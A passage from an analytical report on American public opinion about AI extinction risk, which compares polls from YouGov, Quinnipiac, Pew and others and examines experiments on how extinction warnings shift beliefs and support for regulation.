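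*Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reports that 69% of Americans said they had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. The Reuters/Ipsos poll surveyed 1,277 adults and ended on 20 September 2026. The 69% figure is about double the Observatory's latest figure, but it measures a less demanding kind of awareness, since someone can see a headline about companies wanting to slow down without learning that some of their staff fear human extinction. People may also overstate how closely they follow the news.

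### Concern once the question describes the danger

Many more people express concern when a pollster asks them about the danger directly. In Quinnipiac's national poll of adults, released on 30 September 2026, 38% were very concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" and 35% were somewhat concerned, while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

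Six months earlier, YouGov (2026) had asked 1,099 adult citizens how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Only 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 45%. The two polls' totals differ by 28 points, although a newspaper might well describe both polls in the same words.

Some of the gap comes from people without an opinion. YouGov offered "not sure" as an answer and 18% chose it, whereas about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Among respondents with an opinion, 54% were concerned in YouGov's poll and 74% in Quinnipiac's. That gap is 20 points instead of 28, so the undecided account for about 8 points.

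The wording probably accounts for more. People can be concerned about a potential threat they never expect to materialise, but it is harder to be concerned that AI "will cause" the end of humanity without thinking this fairly likely. The summer's incidents and Coxon's resignation also happened between the two polls and may have raised concern. However, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, put concern at 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives. Unless moderates were far more worried than either group, YouGov's national figure was still well below 73%.

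The news site Politico instead asked how large people thought the risk was. Public First, a London polling firm, questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, the week after Coxon resigned. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

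The word "terrified" in that headline overstates the result. The majority includes people who chose "moderate", the mildest of the three answers that count as seeing a risk, and without them the share is 37%. Still, about one American in six chose "almost certain", which is remarkable because it is a stronger answer than most of the experts who issue warnings would give. Hubinger, whose post caused such alarm that month, had put the probability at more than 10%.

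Politico's figures are also slightly less precise than they look. The published margin of error of 2.2 points matches the formula for a simple random sample, so it apparently leaves out the design effect. CBS News (2026) polled the same number of adults with YouGov in May 2026 and published a margin of 2.7 points.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that when CBS polled Americans again in September, most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This question is closer to the alignment problem than Quinnipiac's or Politico's because it specifies that the AI system itself would do the harm. It also covers much less severe harm, so people could answer yes if they worried that an AI agent would injure a few people, even if they didn't believe AI would cause extinction.

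### Has concern grown?

YouGov has repeated its question about the end of the human race often enough to show a trend. Its spring 2023 poll had 20,810 respondents, and the later polls with known sample sizes had about 1,100. MarketingProfs, a trade site for marketers, reported the 2024 result, and YouGov (2025) published the March and June 2025 results.

| YouGov survey | Very or somewhat concerned |
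|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 46% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

Concern fell by 10 points between spring 2023 and the end of 2024, while the warnings were losing much of their prominence, and then recovered. It rose 6 points from March to June 2025. If both surveys had margins of error of about 4 points, the margin on the change is about 5.7 points, so the rise is only just larger than chance would explain. The further 2-point rise by April 2026 is well within the margin.

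By the spring of 2026, concern had only returned to its level of three years earlier. Over roughly the same period, the share of the Observatory's participants who named AI as a possible cause of extinction doubled, from 12% in April 2023 to 24% in December 2025. Perhaps most of the people who learned to connect AI with extinction would have said they were concerned anyway. In that case, the warnings made existing unease more specific but did not create much new unease. The 2023 and 2026 levels of concern are not perfectly comparable, because the question came last in a three-question poll in 2023 but followed more than two dozen others, most of them about AI, in 2026.

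Liberals and conservatives have also diverged in ways the national figures don't show. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, concern had risen by 19 points among liberals but had not changed among conservatives. Conservatives lived through the same three years of warnings, so news exposure alone cannot explain the rise. Liberals may have found the people giving the warnings more credible, or come to associate AI with a president and companies they already disliked.

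Other polls that month also found a partisan divide, though its size varied. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. "Risks" can mean anything from deepfakes to extinction, so the larger gap may have little to do with concern about losing control of AI.

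Some evidence suggests that people who know more about AI worry more. In YouGov's survey of late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, 13 points above the national figure. The Monmouth polls of 2015 and 2023 found little such difference between people who had heard a lot about AI and people who had not. The 49% has a wide margin of error because few people claim to know a great deal about AI, and some of those who do overestimate their knowledge.

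### How much depends on the wording

The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 was a good test of public opinion because pollsters could show people the sentence that Hinton, Altman and others had signed. Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,407 adults within days of the statement's publication and found that 59% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulating AI, found 70% agreement.

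Small choices in survey design can produce a gap of 11 points between pollsters. If Rethink Priorities had counted only the people who took a side, its figure would have been 69%. It also asked the same people whether they supported or opposed the statement, instead of whether they agreed with it. Support was 58%, almost the same as agreement, but fewer people opposed the statement (22%) than had disagreed with it, and more were neutral (18%). Some people who will say they disagree with a statement seem unwilling to say they oppose it.

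Rethink Priorities recruited its participants through Prolific, as the Observatory does, but used multilevel regression and poststratification to correct for differences between them and the population. This method first estimates how answers vary with traits such as age, education, party and state. It then predicts the whole population's answers by weighting those estimates by how common each combination of traits is, according to census-type figures. This makes the 59% a better estimate than a raw count of volunteers, although the usual limits of opt-in samples still apply.

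Respondents give up nothing by agreeing with the statement, and Rethink Priorities cautions that those who agree may still reject the specific policies that would make AI a priority on the scale of pandemics.

Specifying a time limit has an even larger effect on the answers. In April 2023 YouGov asked how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction, without giving a time limit, and 44% said very or somewhat likely. When Rethink Priorities asked about fixed periods that same month, 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, and only 9% within 10. The answer scales differed a little, but much of the fear YouGov recorded was probably about the distant future. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in 300 years could answer "very likely" and still see no reason for action this decade.

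In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked people for the probability, in per cent, that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, higher than Hinton's estimate, but a minority of very high answers pulled the average up. Half the population would give 15% or less, the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of people would say exactly zero. Many people also lack a clear sense of what a 15% probability means, so the answers are probably better for comparing members of the public with each other than with experts.

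Even the word "AI" may affect people's answers. In March 2026 YouGov asked how concerned people were that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. A few weeks later, 45% were concerned that AI would do so. The first figure should be at least as high as the second, because "a technology" includes AI as well as nuclear and biological weapons. The 4-point difference could be chance, but the first figure shows no sign of the extra concern those weapons should have added. People seem to respond to the danger a question brings to mind rather than to all the dangers it covers.

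### What people fear more

After its question about human survival, Quinnipiac asked Americans whether they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. People using AI concerned 52% more, while 33% chose autonomous agents. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that AI would do no harm to humanity.

The survival question, like YouGov's question about the end of the human race, did not specify how AI would do the damage, and this result indicates that many of the 73% were evidently more worried about misuse. The 33% is closer to the share whose main fear is the one that alignment researchers describe. The share who fear autonomous agents a great deal may be larger, because it can include people who fear misuse more.

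In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, respondents rated their concern about 10 possible results of AI, chosen at random for each person from a list of 15. Everyone then answered the question about the end of the human race. The table shows seven of the 15 items, with extinction added for comparison.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 81% |
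| A decline of human oversight in decision-making | 57% | 80% |
| Erosion of personal privacy | 54% | 81% |
| More powerful surveillance states | 52% | 75% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 72% |
| Reinforcement of societal biases | 37% | 65% |
| The end of the human race | 18% | 45% |

Extinction ranks last by a wide margin, especially in "very concerned" answers, which were at least twice as common for each of the other 15 items. But the second-highest item in this table, a decline of human oversight, is related to loss of control. Some respondents may have been thinking of a machine that nobody can switch off, but the phrase also covers an insurer that lets software reject claims. A safe reading is that far more Americans are concerned about handing decisions to machines than about AI causing human extinction.

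Concern about jobs also depends on whose jobs they are. While 76% of Americans were concerned about AI replacing human jobs, only 36% of employed people were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay to it, a smaller share than were concerned about the end of the human race. Evidently people answer many of these questions with society in mind rather than because they expect to be harmed themselves.

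Expecting a harm is also different from being concerned about it. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. No poll has found nearly as many people expecting extinction.

Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 adults in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half gave this rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China.

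The two goals also differ in how directly people connect them with their own lives. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was that it would take jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running on the local motorway day and night.

### Concern without priority

The best evidence on how high the issue ranks among people's concerns comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, an online magazine, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

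Those three figures are enough to work out the rest, to the nearest point or so:

| | AI among top two issues | AI not among top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks extinction by AI is likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Does not think so, or is unsure | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of voters who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity (2 in 27) ranked AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 in 73). These shares are approximate because of rounding, but the difference is very small. Most of the voters who ranked AI as a top issue did not expect extinction, so they presumably had other reasons, such as jobs or data centres.

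Jain's headline says that these voters "don't care", which goes too far, because voters could choose only two issues in the poll and may care about many more. Kobe Yank-Jacobs and the magazine's editor, Jerusalem Demsas, discussed another explanation with Jain, that the danger stays theoretical as long as people see no effect on their own lives. Voters may also think extinction lies far in the future, or that no politician could prevent it. The poll question does not distinguish between these reasons, although a voter who thinks the danger is remote might change priorities after an accident, while one who thinks nothing can be done might not.

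Jain thinks opinion could move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real, and compares AI with abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court did it. The Argument ran its poll before most of the widely reported incidents of summer 2026 and well before Coxon's resignation, so the 6% may have been out of date by the autumn.

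Americans had treated AI risk as a low priority since the first wave of warnings. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves and society. An estimated 72% of Americans worried only a little or not at all. Rethink Priorities repeated the question at the start of June, after Hinton had left Google and the Center for AI Safety had published its statement, and the share was 68%. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, where 50% would mean no difference.

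### How the answers fit together

The word "concerned" causes much of the confusion. Rethink Priorities points out that people asked how concerned they are about AI ending the human race might answer according to how probable they think it is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Nearly everyone would agree that extinction would be very bad, so a person who answers on that basis can sincerely choose "very concerned" while rarely thinking about it. In April 2023, 46% of Americans in YouGov's poll were concerned about AI ending the human race, while 28% in Rethink Priorities' poll worried more than a little about AI's negative effects of any kind, including extinction.

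One person could give all of these common survey answers without contradicting herself. For example, a woman might put the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 at 15%, the median answer in 2023. A risk of that size to everyone alive is worth some concern, so she tells Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned and Politico's pollsters that the risk is moderate. She also agrees with the one-sentence statement. But 15% is not "likely", so she is not among The Argument's 27%. If the Observatory asks her for three causes of extinction, she may list nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic because she thinks each is more probable. She worries more about criminals with AI than about AI agents, since she has read about scams and deepfakes for years. When asked for her top two political issues, she mentions prices and health care.

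Rethink Priorities warns that polls on a topic this new to most people may collect "pseudo-opinions", which respondents make up on the spot when asked. This would help explain why the wording of questions has so much influence. Rethink Priorities also looked for signs that people hide their fears so as not to seem unhinged, or exaggerate them so as not to seem naive. In April 2023 it asked respondents what share of Americans they thought would call extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13%, not far from the 9% who gave that answer themselves. The gap would probably be larger if many people had been hiding their fears, though respondents may simply have guessed badly about others.

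In the same survey, daily worry about AI was much more strongly associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good than with expecting extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests that job loss and other social harms are easier to imagine, and that people dwell on them because they might still be able to prepare. It also notes that a question about overall harm covers everything a person dislikes about AI, including extinction, so the answers would predict worry better in any case.

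## What experiments show about the effect of warnings

Americans' daily worry about AI hardly changed between April and June 2023, despite the well-known warnings issued in between. The warnings may have had no effect, or they may have frightened some people while the experience of using ChatGPT reassured others, leaving the average about the same. Two polls cannot distinguish between these possibilities, however large their samples.

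Comparing people who have heard a warning with people who have not is no better, because

gap between the groups = effect of the warning + gap that would have existed anyway

Suppose 60% of people who read about Coxon's resignation want slower AI development, compared with 50% of those who missed the story. People who already distrusted AI companies may have been more likely to click on it, which could explain the whole 10-point gap. If a researcher instead chooses at random who reads a warning, distrustful people are equally likely to be in either group, so their prior distrust adds nothing to the gap on average.

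Random assignment also rules out other news as the cause of a difference between groups. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested a warning about AI on Americans between 17 and 27 March 2020, just as Covid was closing schools and workplaces. If the pandemic made people gloomier about technology, it affected both those who read the warning and those who did not.

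Several of the experiments on AI warnings used volunteers from online panels, and randomly assigning volunteers to groups does not make them typical of the population. If they react more strongly to a warning than other people would, the measured effect is too large for the population.

### Belief in the risk

Headlines about extinction make people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introductory text. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT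 rewrite real headlines to sound like *The New York Times*.

Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that AI would cause such catastrophes or be capable of causing them. The extinction headlines raised the average rating by 0.28 in February and by 0.25 in June, as if about one reader in four had moved up a point and the rest had stayed put. In June the researchers also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the average rose by 0.31. That is only about 3% of the scale's length, compared with 6 or 7% on the shorter scale.

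The result on the longer scale is also less certain. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all of them were false, about three or four would pass the usual test by chance, because it passes one false hypothesis in 20. They therefore adjusted their P values, which give the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one measured. The adjustment raised P on the longer scale from 0.04 to 0.25, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Both results on the shorter scale stayed below the cut-off.

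The question's wording limits what can be concluded from the rise. A reader can decide that AI could cause a catastrophe without thinking that it will. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi noticed that the question might not separate how likely an outcome was from how bad it would be, so they added a question on each. The increase they report in belief in existential risk comes from the original, broader question.

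A full article can have a stronger effect than a few headlines. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment from an Oxford master's dissertation, in which 1,200 Americans read one of three articles or, in the control group, none. All three articles explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. One focused only on the risks, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

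The frightening article raised perceived risk the most and the hopeful one the least. In the control group, 2% rated the existential risk from AI "extremely high", the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 9% of those who read the frightening article. If the four groups were equal in size, those percentages represent about 6 and 27 people. The share who rated the risk "extremely low" was a third as large among readers of the frightening article as in the control group. But the experiment used only one article of each kind, and as Otto of the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out to Johanna, something other than emotional tone could have caused the difference.

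Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction warnings fail because reminders of death make people defensive, so that they minimise or reject the message. If most readers reacted that way, a warning should not raise average belief in the risk, but average belief rose in both sets of experiments. A weaker version of the theory remains plausible, because Johanna's participants found the frightening article less credible than the others, which reduced its effect.

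An hour of live argument can also change people's estimates of AI risk, at least among those who choose to attend. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares summarised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, partly by raising counterarguments, before the audience asked its own questions. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Eighty-nine people answered both times.

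| Had heard or read about the risk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| All, including one who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. These figures are rough, because people chose among seven ranges and the calculation uses the midpoint of each. This method can count a rise from 39% to 41% as 20 points and miss a rise from 41% to 59%. The fall among experts came from just two people.

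The study had no control group, but this matters less than in most before-and-after studies because hardly any news can have reached the audience within an hour. The bigger problem is that people who have just heard a persuasive speaker may give the answer that seems expected, even in an anonymous poll. Soares also gave the talk and was one of the two people who analysed the results. Forty attendees answered the first survey but could not be matched to a second one. If some of them left early because the talk did not impress them, the results from the remaining 89 overstate its effect.

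The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before the talk was in the 40–60% range, whereas AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Even the newcomers had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, so the 12-point rise is a poor guide to how an average American would respond.

Attendees who had read a great deal about the risk arrived with estimates no higher than those of attendees who had read only a little. The Monmouth polls had shown a similar pattern. If warnings had large and lasting effects, the well-read attendees would probably have started higher. The effects may fade, or further reading may expose people to good counterarguments. It may also be that people who knew little about the subject came only if they were already worried.

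### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. It reflected a common objection to the extinction warnings, often called the distraction hypothesis, which holds that people and institutions have limited attention, so time spent on a speculative catastrophe leaves less for problems such as biased software or deepfakes. *Nature*'s editors added that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

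In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) defends the warnings, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He uses the risk of commercial flying, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole species. One objection is that this rule would forbid almost anything, because someone can always imagine a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. Price replies that the probabilities researchers give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. He also sees no reason to choose between the two kinds of risk, since good regulation has to deal with both and decisions made now can limit later options.

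This argument is about which risks deserve attention. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments mainly tested whether concern about one risk actually reduces concern about the other. The table shows how reading extinction headlines changed people's ratings of present harms, compared with reading no headlines.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
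| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of the harms within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if the harms occurred | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines distracted readers, these changes should be negative. Only the May result for impact is negative, and it falls just short of the usual cut-off for statistical significance. When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in June with more participants, the rating rose slightly. They reasonably conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction.

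In the February experiment, headlines about extinction even raised belief that AI can cause present harms. The increase was 0.18, almost two-thirds as large as the increase in belief that AI can cause a catastrophe. Perhaps readers concluded that AI was powerful or dangerous in general. If so, a warning about one risk can make people warier of others, and some of the concern that polls record about jobs or deepfakes may come from warnings about other risks. The June experiment did not clearly confirm this spillover, so it is only a possibility.

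The experiments are a weaker test of the editorial's main worry because participants can rate extinction risk higher without rating anything else lower. But a parliament that spends a day on one subject has less time for others. Journalists, lawmakers and research funders might still neglect present harms even if the public does not.

Participants also rated the impact of existential risks, if they occurred, about as high as that of present harms. The ten-point scale probably left too little room to show the difference, since hardly anyone would believe that biased software is as bad as the end of humanity.

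### Support for AI, regulation and a pause

Johanna's experiment is evidence against *Nature*'s other claim, that talk of all-powerful AI weakens the case for regulation. Participants said whether they would support a federal agency that regulated AI much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Support was significantly higher in all three groups that had read about existential risk than in the control group. It was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences between the three articles could be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think regulation would work, which may have made up for their being less afraid.

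The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Participants had first read a short overview of opinions on a pause, so they knew some people opposed it. This is the most direct experimental evidence that a warning about losing control can change how fast people want AI to develop. But it comes from a single experiment, and the articles also warned about misuse, so the effect cannot be attributed to alignment risk alone.

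Johanna calls fear a major driver of support for a pause, but the experiment does not establish this, because it randomly assigned articles and participants reported afterwards how they had felt. People who are easily frightened may also favour caution for other reasons. Johanna recommends interpreting the results with some caution because the study tested too many things without robust hypotheses.

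A one-sentence warning has much less effect than an article. Bingaman and colleagues gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI. Some also read a sentence saying that, according to "some", AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". A second group read a sentence about AI improving lives and solving many of the world's problems, a third read both sentences, and a fourth read neither. Everyone then answered three questions, on developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 (least support for AI) to 4 (most).

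| What participants read | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Only the definition | 2.50 |
| The warning | 2.41 |
| The hopeful sentence | 2.59 |
| Both sentences | 2.55 |

The only statistically significant difference was between the warning and the hopeful sentence. Compared with the definition alone, the warning lowered support by 0.09, which could easily be chance. The two groups had 490 and 469 members and a standard deviation, or typical spread of answers, of 0.93, so the standard error of the difference is

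0.93 × √(1/490 + 1/469) ≈ 0.06

and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a rise of 0.03 to a fall of 0.21. A large effect is ruled out, but a modest one is not.

Bingaman and colleagues also showed some participants pictures. Images of killer machines from films, such as the robot from *The Terminator*, made no clear difference on their own. Support was lowest, at 2.22, when these images appeared with the warning, and highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful sentence appeared with pictures of the voice assistants Alexa and Siri. The researchers suggest that people who know little about AI need the text to interpret a picture.

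Zhang and Dafoe's short message in 2018 had also failed to change views on military AI or cooperation with China. Message length is an obvious explanation for the difference from Johanna's results, but not the only one. The earlier experiments took place before ChatGPT, when the danger may have seemed more remote. They also measured different opinions. Someone who accepts that AI might end humanity can still support its development because they want it to diagnose cancer, while supporting a regulator or a six-month pause is a fairly direct response to the danger.

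Hoes and Gilardi asked participants whether they supported a petition for responsible AI development and would sign it, and in May they added questions on AI policy. The answers could have added a good deal to the evidence on warnings, but the article's main text covers only beliefs about risks and benefits.

People can also support regulation without accepting the warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on separate focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, held in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. Those in the first round supported six proposed measures, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Strong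 support for regulating AI in a poll is therefore weak evidence that people fear losing control of it.

### Which messages and messengers persuade

Campaigners have mostly wanted to know which warning works best, and Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that extinction is the wrong choice. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Participants therefore saw each message about three times on average, alongside different alternatives, and could not rate every message as important.

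Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about AI and weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This is good evidence of which messages people prefer, but very weak evidence of whether the messages persuade them. The ranking would have a top and a bottom theme whether all 18 messages changed people's minds or none did, and no one measured participants' beliefs before and after. People may also be poor judges of what would make them act, so the theme they find most compelling may not be the one that gets them to write to a politician. In the researchers' own focus groups, for example, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to their own job with politics,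 because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

The ranking is thus compatible with the experiments in which extinction warnings changed beliefs. Johanna also found that people who had read the frightening or the hopeful article were more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about the risks in the next six months. The effects were small, and participants reported only what they intended to do.

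The effect of a warning also depends on its audience. A campaigner's essay, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, reports that a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used extinction risk to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly. It also argues that extinction is the wrong subject for building public pressure. These claims could both be true, since a politician in a private meeting has time for a long argument and some power to act on it.

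Engagious' focus groups suggest that the evidence behind a warning can matter more than its subject. The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run companies building the technology, as a reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script instead described the Hugging Face hack. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and talk of the danger no longer struck them as fearmongering.

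The July result may help explain why concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals but not conservatives between 2023 and September 2026. For most of that period, company heads were among the most prominent people giving warnings. If conservatives discounted those warnings, more of them from the same people would have changed little. But if this explanation is right, the incidents of summer 2026 should have raised conservatives' concern, and YouGov's September figures show no sign that they did. Perhaps most conservatives, like the participants before their session, had still not heard about the hack in enough detail.

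The comparison between the two rounds is much weaker evidence than an experiment, because Engagious did not randomly assign people to the scripts and other things changed between July and August. In the second script, Engagious acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument, that AI makes people stupid, with a more popular one, that it is dehumanising. The summary describes the improvement as sizable but gives no figures. The firm was also looking for an effective case for regulation, and it tested the hack as part of a longer argument that began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, so it is unknown how well the hack would have worked without that introduction.

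The two campaign studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test well before the widely reported incidents, when a message about losing control of AI had to rely mostly on forecasts. They argued that warnings about abstract dangers fail because people can't connect them with anything they have experienced. In August 2026 Engagious could use a real example, and it seems to have had the effect their argument implies.

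Trusted news outlets may also be more persuasive than others. In the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, people rated their concern from 0 to 10 before and after an item of news coverage. Concern rose especially sharply, by more than 2.5 points, in the group that saw an item from *The Economist*. But the outlets published different stories, so the rise may have come from a frightening story rather than trust in the outlet. Testing the outlet's effect would require showing everyone the same text and changing only the outlet's name. For the same reason, it is unclear from the focus groups whether conservatives rejected Altman and Amodei personally or would have rejected a forecast from anyone.

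None of this research tested warnings from someone like Coxon, who had left the company he was accusing. Engagious finished its focus groups three weeks before he posted.

### Lasting effects and trust

All the experiments measured opinions straight after the warning or, at Harvard, the same evening, and none measured them again weeks later. Bingaman and colleagues recommended research on how long the effects last and on what happens when people see the same message repeatedly. Both matter a great deal for explaining a change in opinion over several years. An article that raises someone's fear only for an afternoon may not affect the next month's polls, even with a hundred million views, but small effects that accumulate could produce a large shift.

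In national polls, concern about AI ending humanity fell during the lull in prominent warnings up to the end of 2024. The effect of the early warnings may have worn off, but people had also spent that time using chatbots without coming to harm, which could also explain the fall.

Experiments with one-sided texts probably overstate the effect of a single warning in ordinary life, where news coverage mixes warnings with favorable stories, such as reports of medical breakthroughs. Participants who read both of Bingaman and colleagues' sentences supported AI about as much as those who read neither. One-sided experiments may still understate the effect of months of warnings.

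The experiments also did not test whether warnings about losing control change trust in the companies that develop AI. The nearest evidence concerns trust in chatbots. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes an experiment with 500 people on using chatbots for health information. Average trust was 3.13 among those who saw no explicit notice about the risks and 2.73 among those who saw one. The gap is 0.45 standard deviations, so about two-thirds of the people who saw no notice trusted chatbots more than the average person who saw one. The notices did not significantly change how confident people felt about deciding when to rely on a chatbot.

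Information about risk can reduce trust in an AI product. But learning that a chatbot makes mistakes gives a patient a direct reason to doubt its next answer, while learning that some future system might escape control does not. People may also doubt a product without doubting the company that makes it. When a chief executive warns that AI might kill everyone, one listener may admire the honesty and another may ask why the company is still building it. Average trust ratings could hide both reactions, so researchers would have to ask participants why they trust or distrust the company as well as how much.

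## Excitement, concern and the preferred speed of development

Repeated polls are needed to show how opinions changed over several years, since experiments can only show whether a warning changes them within hours. The main long-run American measure comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked a probability sample of adults six times since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned.

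| Survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise in concern happened between December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and early August 2023. Concern rose by 14 points in those eight months and has stayed within 2 points of that level since. The 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points. If the other surveys were about as precise, the margin of error for a change between two surveys is about 2.5 points, so chance could explain every change in concern after 2023.

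When concern jumped, the share of people who were equally excited and concerned fell by 10 percentage points, and the share who were more excited than concerned fell by 5. Most of the newly concerned people probably had mixed feelings before, rather than being mainly excited.

The question is about AI in daily life, so the answers are a limited measure of fear of losing control of AI. One respondent may be thinking of homework, customer service or fake videos. Another may enjoy having a chatbot plan a holiday but still fear that a future system will escape control. The 2021 wording also differed slightly, describing AI as computer programs that learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. The latest survey ended on 28 June 2026, more than two months before Coxon's resignation.

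The answers show only which feeling is stronger. Quinnipiac University asked about each feeling separately in March 2026, and Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reported that 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited. These shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of Americans were both. The 9% in Pew Research Center's latest survey are only the people whose excitement outweighs their concern, and many others feel some excitement too.

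### Young adults have caught up

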